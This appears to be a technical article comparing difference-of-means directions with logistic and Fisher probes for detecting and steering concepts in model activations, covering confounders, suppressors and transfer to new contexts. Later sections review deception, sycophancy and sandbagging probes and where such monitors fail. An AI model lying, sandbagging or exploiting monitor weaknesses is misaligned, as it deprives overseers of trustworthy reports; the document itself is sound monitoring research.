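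The gap between the class means is largest along Δ, so the difference of means maximises predictive value (R²) times variance. The Fisher discriminant maximises R² alone, so it can choose a direction along which the activations vary little, provided that this variation tracks the label closely. In the last row of the table, for example, the classes are further apart on the truth axis, but the probe follows the probability axis, which has lower variance.

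Raising V to a power γ gives a family of directions, with the Fisher discriminant at γ = 0, the difference of means at γ = 1, and the direction of greatest overall variance as γ goes to infinity. Fel and colleagues tested the family on an image classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. In its training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the classifier could label them from the background alone. They estimated a direction for the background from separate images and trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on it. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

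The Fisher direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one, lower than a logistic probe. Fel and colleagues suggest that the Fisher direction fell on coordinates that barely vary, so the classifier could still use the background through the others. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better than with the difference of means. The experiment supports using the difference of means to control what a classifier relies on, but the broad plateau means that γ = 1 is not the only good choice.

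### Filters and patterns

In their neuroimaging paper, Haufe and colleagues distinguish patterns from filters. A pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. A filter is a set of weights for estimating the signal from the measurements. The difference of means is a pattern, and a probe's weight vector is a filter.

Their simplest example has two electrodes. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal reaches only the first electrode.

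An uninformative channel can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, the class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and identical in the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also prove that one can recover the pattern from a filter w:

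a = Σw / variance of the scores

Here Σ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. The formula works because Σw is the covariance between each entry of the activation and the score w·x, so it measures how much each entry varies with the score. In the city-size example, Σ has the rows (8.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). Multiplying it by the probe, (0.676, −0.432), gives (3.70, 0), which points along truth.

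One could use this conversion on a probe whose training labels are no longer available, because estimating Σ requires no labels. With labels, computing the difference of means is simpler. The conversion's accuracy depends on how well the filter extracts the signal, because any noise left in the scores carries over into the pattern.

They tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, the average correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for unpenalised weights and 0.76 for weights with an L2 penalty. Multiplying the weights by the covariance raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label, which is proportional to the difference of means, did equally well. The filters also consistently gave large weights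 across datasets to an area that contained the distractor but no signal, so stable weights do not prove that a feature belongs to the concept.

Converting a filter into a pattern does not remove a nuisance feature that is correlated with the label. In the first row of the table, the probe was (4, 0.3), which is 4 degrees from the true direction. Multiplying it by Σ gives a multiple of (4, 3), which is 37 degrees away. The conversion always gives the direction of the difference of means, with any nuisance features it contains. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither filters nor patterns can separate signals that occur together.

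### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that improves a prediction without being predictive by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better from a blood pressure reading if it adjusts for the patient's age. The model then gives age a weight, although age alone does not help predict the disease.

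In the city-size example, the vertical coordinate of the activation is a suppressor. It has the same average for true and false statements, so it gives an AUROC of 0.5 alone, yet the probe's weight on it is −0.64 times the weight on the horizontal coordinate. This ratio equals −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the two coordinates within a class, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the horizontal and vertical coordinates. If the vertical coordinate varied less but kept the same correlation, its weight would be larger in magnitude.

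Suppressors also make it unclear what it means for a classifier to use a feature. In another example from the same paper, a measurement equals the label minus an unrelated quantity. Adding the quantity back recovers the label, so the optimal classifier gives the measurement and the quantity equal weight, even though its output is independent of the quantity. A large weight on a demographic attribute could likewise mean that a model is correcting for the attribute rather than discriminating by it.

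A confounder, such as statement probability, is correlated with the label, while a suppressor is not. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), common methods for explaining models do not distinguish between the two. If a suspected nuisance feature has its own labels, one can compare its average in the two classes. A clear difference suggests a confounder, which affects both the difference of means and the probe. If the averages match but the probe still gives the feature weight, the feature is a suppressor and enters only the probe's direction.

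### Tests with a known concept direction

For most concepts in a language model, nobody knows the true direction, so we can't measure either estimator's error. Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem in image models by adding the concept themselves. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated pictures of artificial birds in which one body part, such as the wing or beak, defined the species and the other parts were random. Each image had a twin without the concept, and the difference between the twins' activations gave the true displacement.

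In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the difference of means had a higher cosine with the true displacement than the weights of a support vector machine, although the support vector machine better separated images with and without the concept. The bird pictures are similar to the city-size example because parts other than the defining one vary independently of the concept. These experiments therefore favour the difference of means partly by design, and they provide weaker evidence about data with correlated concepts.

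The scale of the activations also affected the result, because multiplying an entry by some factor multiplies that entry of the difference of means by the same factor but divides its unpenalised logistic weight by it. For example, if both methods give the direction (1, 1) and the first entry is then made ten times larger, the difference of means becomes (10, 1) and the logistic direction becomes (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. On the skin and X-ray images, rescaling the entries before training brought the classifier's direction closer to the true displacement, but the difference of means was still closer.

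They then retrained models that had learned to rely on the added features, penalizing sensitivity along the direction each method found. In VGG16, an attribution method traced 62% of the prediction to the timestamp before retraining, 54% after retraining with the logistic direction, and 26% after retraining with the difference of means.

The difference of means did not always give better results. When every X-ray had the added brightness, a ResNet-18 retrained with the logistic direction was 74% accurate, against 67% with the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals were correlated with the brightness direction. A stronger correction can also remove useful information. On skin images with the timestamp, using the difference of means raised the same type of network's accuracy from 54% to 73%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 84% to 76%.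 Using the logistic direction raised accuracy to only 60% on the timestamped images, but lowered it to only 83% on ordinary ones.

### Concepts that occur together

Real concepts often occur together, and the difference of means for one concept then also contains others. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed difference-of-means directions for 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Neckties, beards and moustaches tend to appear in pictures of men, and their directions were similar. When the researchers added the necktie direction to an image generator's internal representation, some faces also gained a moustache or glasses.

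The same thing happens with text prompts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction computed from pairs such as a young woman and an old man. Moving along it changed both the age and the gender of the person in the picture.

In language models, the nuisance feature can be the model's answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines directions meant to represent correct reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another. On the contradiction items, the correct answer was "contradiction" and the models' errors were nearly always "entailment", so the difference between successes and failures was mostly the difference between two output words. Using the first principal component of the contrasted activations instead did not help, and steering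 with it reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

Label errors do less damage than correlated concepts. If the same random fraction of each class is mislabelled, the difference of means becomes shorter but keeps its direction, because the two class averages move towards each other along the line between them. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that, in language models, random errors and wrong labels did not systematically turn the direction, but replacing some examples with examples of another behaviour tilted it towards that behaviour. A robust estimator of the mean, designed to limit the influence of outliers, partly corrected the tilt when the two behaviours were unrelated or opposed. When they were positively correlated, the results varied, and in one case the robust estimate was closer to the unwanted behaviour than the ordinary estimate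 was.

### Balancing and reweighting the data

The most direct correction is to give the nuisance feature the same average in both classes. Marks and Tegmark did this by combining the city statements with their negations. Negation reverses the correlation between truth and statement probability, so the correlations in the two sets at least partly cancel when the data are combined.

Partly balancing the contexts reduces a nuisance feature's influence on both directions but doesn't remove it. In the statement probability example, with a variance of 10 for truth and 1 for probability, suppose a fifth of the data comes from the context where the correlation is reversed. The average difference in probability shrinks from 3 to 1.8. The difference of means is then 24 degrees from truth instead of 37, and the Fisher direction is 62 degrees away instead of 82. With an equal mixture, both point exactly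 along truth.

Balancing does not help the probe with a slanted feature that is unrelated to the label. City size was already balanced in the first example, but the probe was still 33 degrees off.

Reweighting existing examples reduces precision. If 90% of the examples come from one context and 10% from another, giving the two contexts equal weight makes an average over 1,000 examples about as precise as one over 360 equally weighted examples. If the nuisance feature always accompanies the concept, there are no counterexamples to weight, so researchers have to create some. Fel and colleagues placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background, which kept bird species out of the background direction even though species and background were inseparable in the training data.

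Balancing also requires someone to think of the nuisance feature and label it. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations that need examples, so ten features would give 1,024 combinations for each class.

### Projecting the nuisance feature out

If the direction u of a nuisance feature is known and has length 1, one can remove it from a concept direction by computing Δ − (u·Δ)u. The result is perpendicular to u. The effect depends on whether the nuisance feature was perpendicular to the concept to begin with, as the angles to truth in the two examples show:

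| Correction | City size: difference of means | City size: probe | Probability: difference of means | Probability: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 33° | 37° | 4°, 37° or 82° |
| Full balance | 0° | 33° | 0° | 0° |
| Projection | 37° | 37° | 0° | 0° |

Projection works perfectly for statement probability, which was perpendicular to truth. For city size, it turns an exact direction into one 37 degrees off, further than the original probe. The result is the direction the probe would approach if city size varied without limit.

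When both the concept and the nuisance feature have labels, regressing each entry of the activation on both labels avoids this damage. The regression estimates how far truth moves the activation while the nuisance feature stays constant. In the example where true statements were about larger cities, it would subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5.8, 2.4) and recover (4, 0). Like reweighting, it needs examples in which the concept and the nuisance feature do not go together.

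Projection can still be worthwhile in practice. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests it on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, using data with natural topic proportions and data in which about 90% of the examples come from one group of topics. Grand-mean centring, a close relative of the difference of means, scored 0.565 with the natural data but 0.306 with the skewed data, where its vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Projecting out the topic direction, computed from topic labels, raised the latter score to 0.583.

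The paper's own method uses the scatter of activations around the concept labels to choose a projection, so it needs no topic labels. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with the topic direction. This result depends on topic being mostly separable from these concepts. A nuisance feature that overlaps with the concept would be harder to remove safely.

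Erogullari and colleagues instead adjust many concept directions at once. They add a weighted penalty to the original fitting objective that grows as the directions depart from right angles. With moderate weights, the directions for celebrity attributes became almost perpendicular, while the average AUROC stayed about the same or rose slightly. AUROC rose for some attributes and fell for others, with the largest drop for "young". Very large weights made detection much worse. When used to add a necktie, the adjusted direction changed the face less than the original direction did.

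The penalty assumes that the true directions are perpendicular. If the true directions for two concepts are 53 degrees apart, like those for truth and city size in the example, turning each equally until they are perpendicular would put both about 18 degrees off. Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC to check that the directions remain correct, but a direction can have a high AUROC and still be a poor estimate of the pattern.

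### Filtering through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set, and it may be able to separate nuisance features that nobody has labelled. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) uses one to clean the activations before estimating a direction. The method averages each feature over the positive examples and over the negative examples, keeps the k features whose averages differ most, and sets the others to zero. It then turns the result back into activations, adds the part of the original that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, and computes the difference of means or trains a probe.

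This selection should remove suppressors, because their averages are the same in both classes. It keeps confounders whose averages differ greatly between the classes, such as statement probability, so it cannot correct the main weakness of the difference of means. The unreconstructed part may also bring nuisance features back.

Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features. They measured the increase in the share of 50 test prompts that produced the desired behaviour. Averaged over the six behaviours, the increases in percentage points were:

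| Features kept | Probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 | 23.3 |
| 2,000 | 14.0 | 21.7 |
| 5,000 | 16.3 | 19.0 |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 23.0 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise results that use the best k for each behaviour. With k chosen this way, filtering improved the probe on four of the six behaviours and the difference of means on five. When all six behaviours shared the same k, filtering made the probe worse on average at every value tested, but improved the difference of means by 2 to 4 points at three of the four values. A single prompt changes a behaviour's score by 2 points, so choosing the best of four values could produce many of the individual gains by chance. Separately, they added the discarded features back in increasing amounts and found that steering generally became less effective, which suggests that at least some of those features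 were harmful noise.

The method requires an autoencoder trained for the specific model and layer, and autoencoder features do not always correspond to single concepts. The autoencoder also contains both kinds of direction. Fel and colleagues explain that the encoder's directions are filters, which detect features, and the decoder's are patterns, which write the features back into the activation. They recommend using the decoder's direction to constrain a model during training and the encoder's to detect the feature.

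*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation with a similar negative one and trains the autoencoder on the differences instead of on the activations themselves. The autoencoder breaks these differences into candidate directions, and someone then has to steer with each one to find out what it represents. The method can reveal a nuisance feature that nobody suspected, but it requires training another network and interpreting its output.

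## Which direction transfers to contexts absent from the training data

Neither difference of means nor logistic regression is reliably better at detecting a concept in new contexts. The better one varies between tests and can change with the layer, the choice of tokens or the variety of the training data. In most of these tests, changing the context lowers the performance of both by more than the gap between them.

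### Why a correction fitted to one context can fail in another

The Fisher discriminant, which logistic regression matches for Gaussian data, favours directions along which training examples of the same class vary little. This helps as long as new activations vary in the same way. In the city-size example, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.990, and it would help more in a new context with a wider range of city sizes.

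The correction makes transfer worse when a feature that hardly varied in the training data varies freely in the new context. Suppose true statements average 4 units higher than false ones on the truth axis, with a variance of 4 within each class. A perpendicular axis encodes sentence length. The training sentences all follow one template, so length has a variance of only 0.1, and the true sentences happen to be half a unit longer on average.

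The difference of means is (4, 0.5), 7 degrees from the truth direction. The Fisher discriminant divides each gap by its variance and gets (1, 5), which is 79 degrees away. On new sentences from the same template, the Fisher discriminant is the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.964 against 0.925. In a context where length has a variance of 4 and no relation to truth, it scores only 0.61, while the difference of means scores 0.92. A change in the spread of length was enough to cause this drop, without the reversed correlation of the sign-flip examples in the previous section.

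Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only when the test statements come from the training dataset. A penalty also keeps the direction closer to the truth direction. In the shrinkage family, setting λ to the average variance, 2.05 in this example, brings it within 19 degrees. A well-penalised probe may therefore transfer much better than the pure Fisher discriminant.

### Early tests on statements of fact

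In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on five sets of text:

- statements about cities
- the same statements plus their negations
- comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"
- those comparisons plus others with "smaller than"
- text with no truth value, ending in either the likeliest next token or the hundredth likeliest

They tested the probes on their other true/false datasets, which included Spanish translations, pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or", and facts about companies.

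The difference of means had a lower average accuracy than logistic regression with LLaMA-2-7B, but the two were about level with the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The smaller model may have been harder for the difference of means because its activations varied more with surface features, a kind of variation the method does not discount. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the smaller model's activations for the number comparisons, the statements clustered by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

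The text with no truth value served as a control. Probes trained on it classified Spanish translations accurately, because true translations are also likely text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely. The probes trained on factual statements must therefore have used more than text probability.

### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

A second experiment from 2023 tested transfer to contexts in which the model's own answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters separately on each of twelve tasks. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For example, Bob's answer to an addition problem has a first digit that is one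 too high. In the sentiment task, Bob counts a product review as positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

They trained the probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, scoring them against the correct answers. In a harder version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The measure was the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

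(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the harder test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a share of 0.68 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
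| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Fisher discriminant (LDA) | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means, contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The last two rows use contrast pairs, in which the researchers append each of the two possible answers to the question and give the probe both activations.

Logistic regression generalised better than the difference of means when only the name changed. When the questions also became harder, the difference of means did about as well on ordinary prompts. Mallen and colleagues report that the difference of means generalised better when only the difficulty changed, from easy to hard questions within Alice's prompts. The Fisher discriminant's low scores are consistent with the argument that a full covariance correction transfers badly, but errors in estimating the covariance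 could also have caused them.

The two methods nearly tied overall in the harder test, but they led on different tasks. The difference of means was ahead on all five arithmetic tasks, including addition (0.87 to 0.74) and subtraction (0.68 to 0.51). Logistic regression was ahead on sentiment, science questions, the hemisphere in which a city lies, and whether one sentence contradicts another (0.83 to 0.65 on the last). Two other tasks, on capitals and authors, provide little information because their floors and ceilings were almost equal. Dividing by such small gaps produced shares from −3.34 to 5.38 for the three probes on ordinary prompts.

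The results also depended on the finetuning method. The main results come from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With full finetuning, on all the models except the largest, logistic regression scored 0.63 and difference of means scored 0.57.

Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by Nora Belrose as a possible reason why the difference of means, Δ, transfers well. The proof shows that every linear probe that discriminates between the classes has a positive inner product with Δ. Δ therefore cannot point the wrong way on the training data, but it could still be almost perpendicular to the direction that works best in a new context.

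The choice of layer was at least as important as the estimator. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels cannot distinguish the two. In Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's wrong answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training context exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin, a rule that requires no labels from Bob's prompts. If the best layer scored 0.98, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.956.

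### What varied training data do to each estimator

Pooling several contexts can reduce a nuisance feature's influence, but it works differently for the two estimators. Suppose truth again has a gap of 4 units, and a nuisance feature runs along (0.6, 0.8), at 53 degrees to truth. Noise has variance 1 in every direction. The nuisance feature averages 3 units higher for true statements than for false ones in context A, and 3 units lower in context B. In context C, which is absent from the training data, it averages 6 units lower.

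When A and B contribute equally, the gaps of +3 and −3 cancel, and the difference of means is exactly (4, 0). Within each class, however, the nuisance feature's centre differs between A and B. True statements lie 1.5 units above their average in A and 1.5 units below it in B, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance along the nuisance direction. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this variance by tilting away from the nuisance feature.

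| Training data | Estimator | Angle to truth | AUROC in A | AUROC in B | AUROC in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Either | 22° | over 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| A and B | Difference of means | 0° | over 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| A and B | Fisher discriminant | 24° | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With pooled data, the difference of means points exactly along the truth direction, but its scores still depend on the nuisance feature because the truth and nuisance directions are not perpendicular. The Fisher discriminant points further from the truth direction but detects truth far better in context C.

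The gaps seldom cancel exactly. If they were +4 and −2, a gap of 1 would remain after pooling. If the nuisance feature were perpendicular to the truth direction, the difference of means would then be 14 degrees from that direction and the Fisher discriminant only 4 degrees, because the feature would still add 2.25 to the variance. The difference of means also depends on label balance. If 80% of the statements in A were true but only 20% of those in B, it would also include 0.6 times the overall difference between the two contexts, whatever its cause.

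Marks and Tegmark found that pooling helped. Adding negations to the city statements raised the average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated translations. The probes may have benefited only from training on sentences that contained "not". The number comparisons are a better test because their sentences are structured very differently from those in the other datasets. A "larger than" statement is true exactly when the first number is larger, and "smaller than" statements reverse this. Training on both kinds still raised accuracy on the other datasets.

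The one exception was the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations, which did poorly in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. The correlations between truth and text probability in the two sets of statements may not fully cancel, because the correlation is stronger in the original statements than in the negated ones.

Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts instead. Their standard setup used a single template per task. The mixed setup chose among ten or more templates with different styles and syntax, and the standardised setup placed varied text before a fixed final question, "Is the statement factually correct?" These are the shares of the gap recovered in Mistral 7B, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones:

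| Probe | Single | Mixed | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference of means, contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

On ordinary prompts, mixing the templates improved logistic regression and left the difference of means unchanged, as expected if mixing adds within-class variance. On contrast pairs, mixing made both estimators worse, which does not fit that explanation. The standardised prompts also contained varied text, yet the difference of means did far better than logistic regression on them. Varied wording does not necessarily reverse any nuisance feature's correlation with truth, so the pooling argument may not apply to these templates. The results also come from a single model.

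A larger test of pooling followed a year later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained both probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then trained them on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds, such as summarising news articles. In the last two steps, they moved the training data closer to the test data. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads rather than the residual stream. The accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B-chat were:

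| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| TruthfulQA | The eight datasets | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets | The eight datasets | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| 41, plus others of the same task | The eight datasets | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All, including the test dataset's own training examples | The eight datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

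Training on more varied data improved the difference of means by about 20 points on the eight datasets and logistic regression by about 15. The amount of data mattered much less, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

Training data closer to the test data helped logistic regression much more than the difference of means. On XSum, a set of news summaries, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% when the training data included examples from every dataset, while the difference of means went from 76% to 78%. Adding a few datasets hardly changes an average over more than forty, but logistic regression can adjust its weights to fit them.

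The difference of means was also more accurate than logistic regression on unfamiliar tasks in Mistral-7B (77.1% to 72.2%) and LLaMA-2-13B-chat (73.9% to 72.6%), although logistic regression was better on five of the eight datasets in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues explain this advantage by saying that the difference of means involves no optimisation and is less likely to overfit. Their accuracies, unlike AUROC, depend on a fixed threshold, because they labelled an answer correct if its score was above zero.

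### Comparisons on newer models

Later studies have moved from simple facts to behaviours that a developer might want to monitor. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted both estimators to the same data from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three concepts:

- For deception, they trained on true facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, cutting off the last five words of each. One test set, AI Liar, pairs identical answers with scenarios that make them honest or deceptive. In the other, Roleplaying, the answers themselves differ.
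- For high-stakes situations, they trained on short synthetic requests and tested on real conversations of several turns.
- For sycophancy, they trained on replies to a professor's claims about subjects such as cities and translations, and tested on replies to claims about arithmetic.

They scored either the last token of the relevant text or every token, averaging the scores in the latter case.

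Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the estimators on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained on labelled honest and deceptive responses and tested on four other kinds of lie: false claims about the model's own identity, denials that it knew a user's gender, wrong answers to questions about biological and cyber weapons, and denials of hazardous knowledge. They took activations at 20% and 66% of the model's depth.

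The AUROCs from both studies are:

| Concept and model | Test context | Activations | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, Llama 8B | AI Liar | last token | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| | | all tokens | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| | Roleplaying | last token | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| | | all tokens | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| High stakes, Llama 8B | Real conversations | last token | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | | all tokens | 0.74 | 0.77 |
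| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | Arithmetic | last token | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| | | all tokens | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Deception, Mistral 24B | Own identity | 20% depth | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| | | 66% depth | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| | User's gender | 20% depth | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| | | 66% depth | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| | Wrong answers | 20% depth | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| | | 66% depth | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| | Denied knowledge | 20% depth | 0.14 | 0.14 |
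| | | 66% depth | 0.19 | 0.13 |

In Llama, which method transfers better depends on which tokens are scored. With the last token, the difference of means did better on three of the four test sets and tied on the fourth. With all tokens, logistic regression did better on three of the four. Some of these gaps are small relative to the sampling error. For sycophancy, the two methods' 95% intervals overlap under both ways of scoring.

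Changes in within-class variation could explain why the difference of means does better at the last token, although Bajwa and Poesio did not test this. They cut the facts in the deception training data short, so the last token there comes from the middle of a sentence, whereas the test replies are complete. A correction for this variation fitted to one kind of token may not suit the other. Averaging over all the tokens would dilute such differences.

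Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by the training-data AUROC of the difference of means, which slightly favours that method. Their scores were also far too low for a strict monitor. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of negative examples, the difference of means on the last token caught 20% of the sycophantic replies. Across the three test sets large enough for this measure, no other combination of estimator and tokens in the table caught more than 8% of the positive examples.

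In Mistral, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47 and the difference of means 0.41. That entire lead comes from lies about the model's identity. Neither average is better than chance, so calling logistic regression the better method would be misleading. On denials of hazardous knowledge, both estimators had an AUROC of 0.14, meaning they ranked the truthful answer as more deceptive than the lie in 86% of pairs. Some feature associated with lying in the training data was probably associated with truthful answers in this test.

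Depth had a larger effect than the estimator on the wrong answers about weapons, where moving to the deeper layer roughly halved both scores. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a new probe within each test set, on activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" These probes averaged 0.93, so the activations contained usable information about these lies, at least after that question.

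The ranking of the methods can also depend on what the concept examples are compared with. Bajwa and Poesio report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 2025. Logistic regression best separated deceptive responses from unrelated text, but the methods performed similarly at separating deceptive responses from honest ones, which is closer to detecting deception itself.

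Results on familiar data are a poor guide to which direction will transfer. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers in three models and three datasets. On held-out examples from the same dataset, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.952 and the difference of means 0.834. They didn't compare the two methods on other datasets, but they measured how the difference-of-means direction changed. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories.

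Lee and colleagues conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But differences in format could also be the cause, because the two halves of TruthfulQA, whose directions have a high cosine, share a format as well as a kind of error. In a small pilot with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself, the difference of means from the prepared answers scored 0.477, no better than chance. Logistic regression also transferred poorly. In Mistral-7B, probes moved to another dataset averaged 0.703 even after adaptation with 500 labelled examples from it, compared with 0.931 for probes trained there from the start.

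*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is one of two further studies that tested only logistic probes on shifted data. It used eight datasets with shifts such as a change of language. Logistic regression on the raw activations often transferred better than a probe on sparse-autoencoder features chosen by the difference between their class averages, so choosing features this way does not guarantee good transfer.

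In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of the activation that transfers. They trained a deception probe on Roleplaying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance in tests. They then split the training activations into principal components, the perpendicular axes of greatest variation, and searched for the components that worked best on each target. Probes that used about 15 of these components, with weights learned only from Roleplaying, scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on underperformance.

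This search used labels from the target context, so it shows what is possible but can't be used on unseen contexts. Keeping the same number of highest-variance components did much worse on both targets. Favouring high-variance directions, which the difference of means does more than the Fisher discriminant does, may therefore not be enough to find the transferable part.

Yoo and Skapars selected components without target labels by having a language model read the training examples at the two ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply in other contexts. A probe on the 19 components with the best ratings scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Nobody has reported whether a difference of means restricted to the same components would transfer better or worse.

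## Why a good classifier can be a poor direction for steering

A classifier's weights are used to score activations, whereas a steering vector is added to them. Weights that score well can steer poorly, because adding them to an activation also moves the nuisance features that the classifier learned to subtract. The difference of means is the only direction guaranteed to raise the score of every linear classifier that beats a constant guess. The guarantee doesn't cover the size of the effect, and it also applies to classifiers that respond only to a correlated nuisance feature.

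### Scores and displacements

As with standardised activations, doubling the values of one entry doubles any displacement along it, but halves the weight the classifier needs there to give the same output. A program can add either the weights or a displacement to an activation, but only the displacement describes a change in the activation.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that the only rule that turns weights into displacements consistently under every invertible linear change of coordinates is the one that always gives zero. For linear rules, this follows from doubling every entry. The weights then halve, and the displacement should double. But a linear rule halves the displacement when the weights halve, so the displacement can only be zero.

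Turning a probe's weights into a displacement requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Adding the weight vector unchanged amounts to choosing the Euclidean inner product. The difference of means needs no such choice because it is already a displacement from one average to another. Probe weights can still be useful for steering, but the Euclidean choice needs a justification. That justification is weakest inside attention heads, where one can change the coordinates of the queries and keys without changing the model's output. This change of coordinates does not affect the residual stream.

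### What adding the weights does to an activation

Let r·x + b be any linear score of the activation, such as one for truth or one for city size. Adding Δ to the activation changes this score by

r·Δ = r·μ₁ − r·μ₀

which is the average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones. A push of Δ therefore changes each score by exactly as much as the two classes differ on it, and leaves a score alone if its class averages are equal.

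Adding the probe's weights to an activation can change a feature even if that feature has the same average in both classes. In the example where city size lay at 53 degrees to truth, the Fisher direction was the truth direction minus 0.54 times the size direction. Moving along the Fisher direction far enough to raise truth by the full gap of 4 units therefore lowers city size by 2.2 units, about 0.7 of its standard deviation. The subtracted term cancels the influence of city size when the probe computes a score, but steering adds that term to the activation and so changes city size itself.

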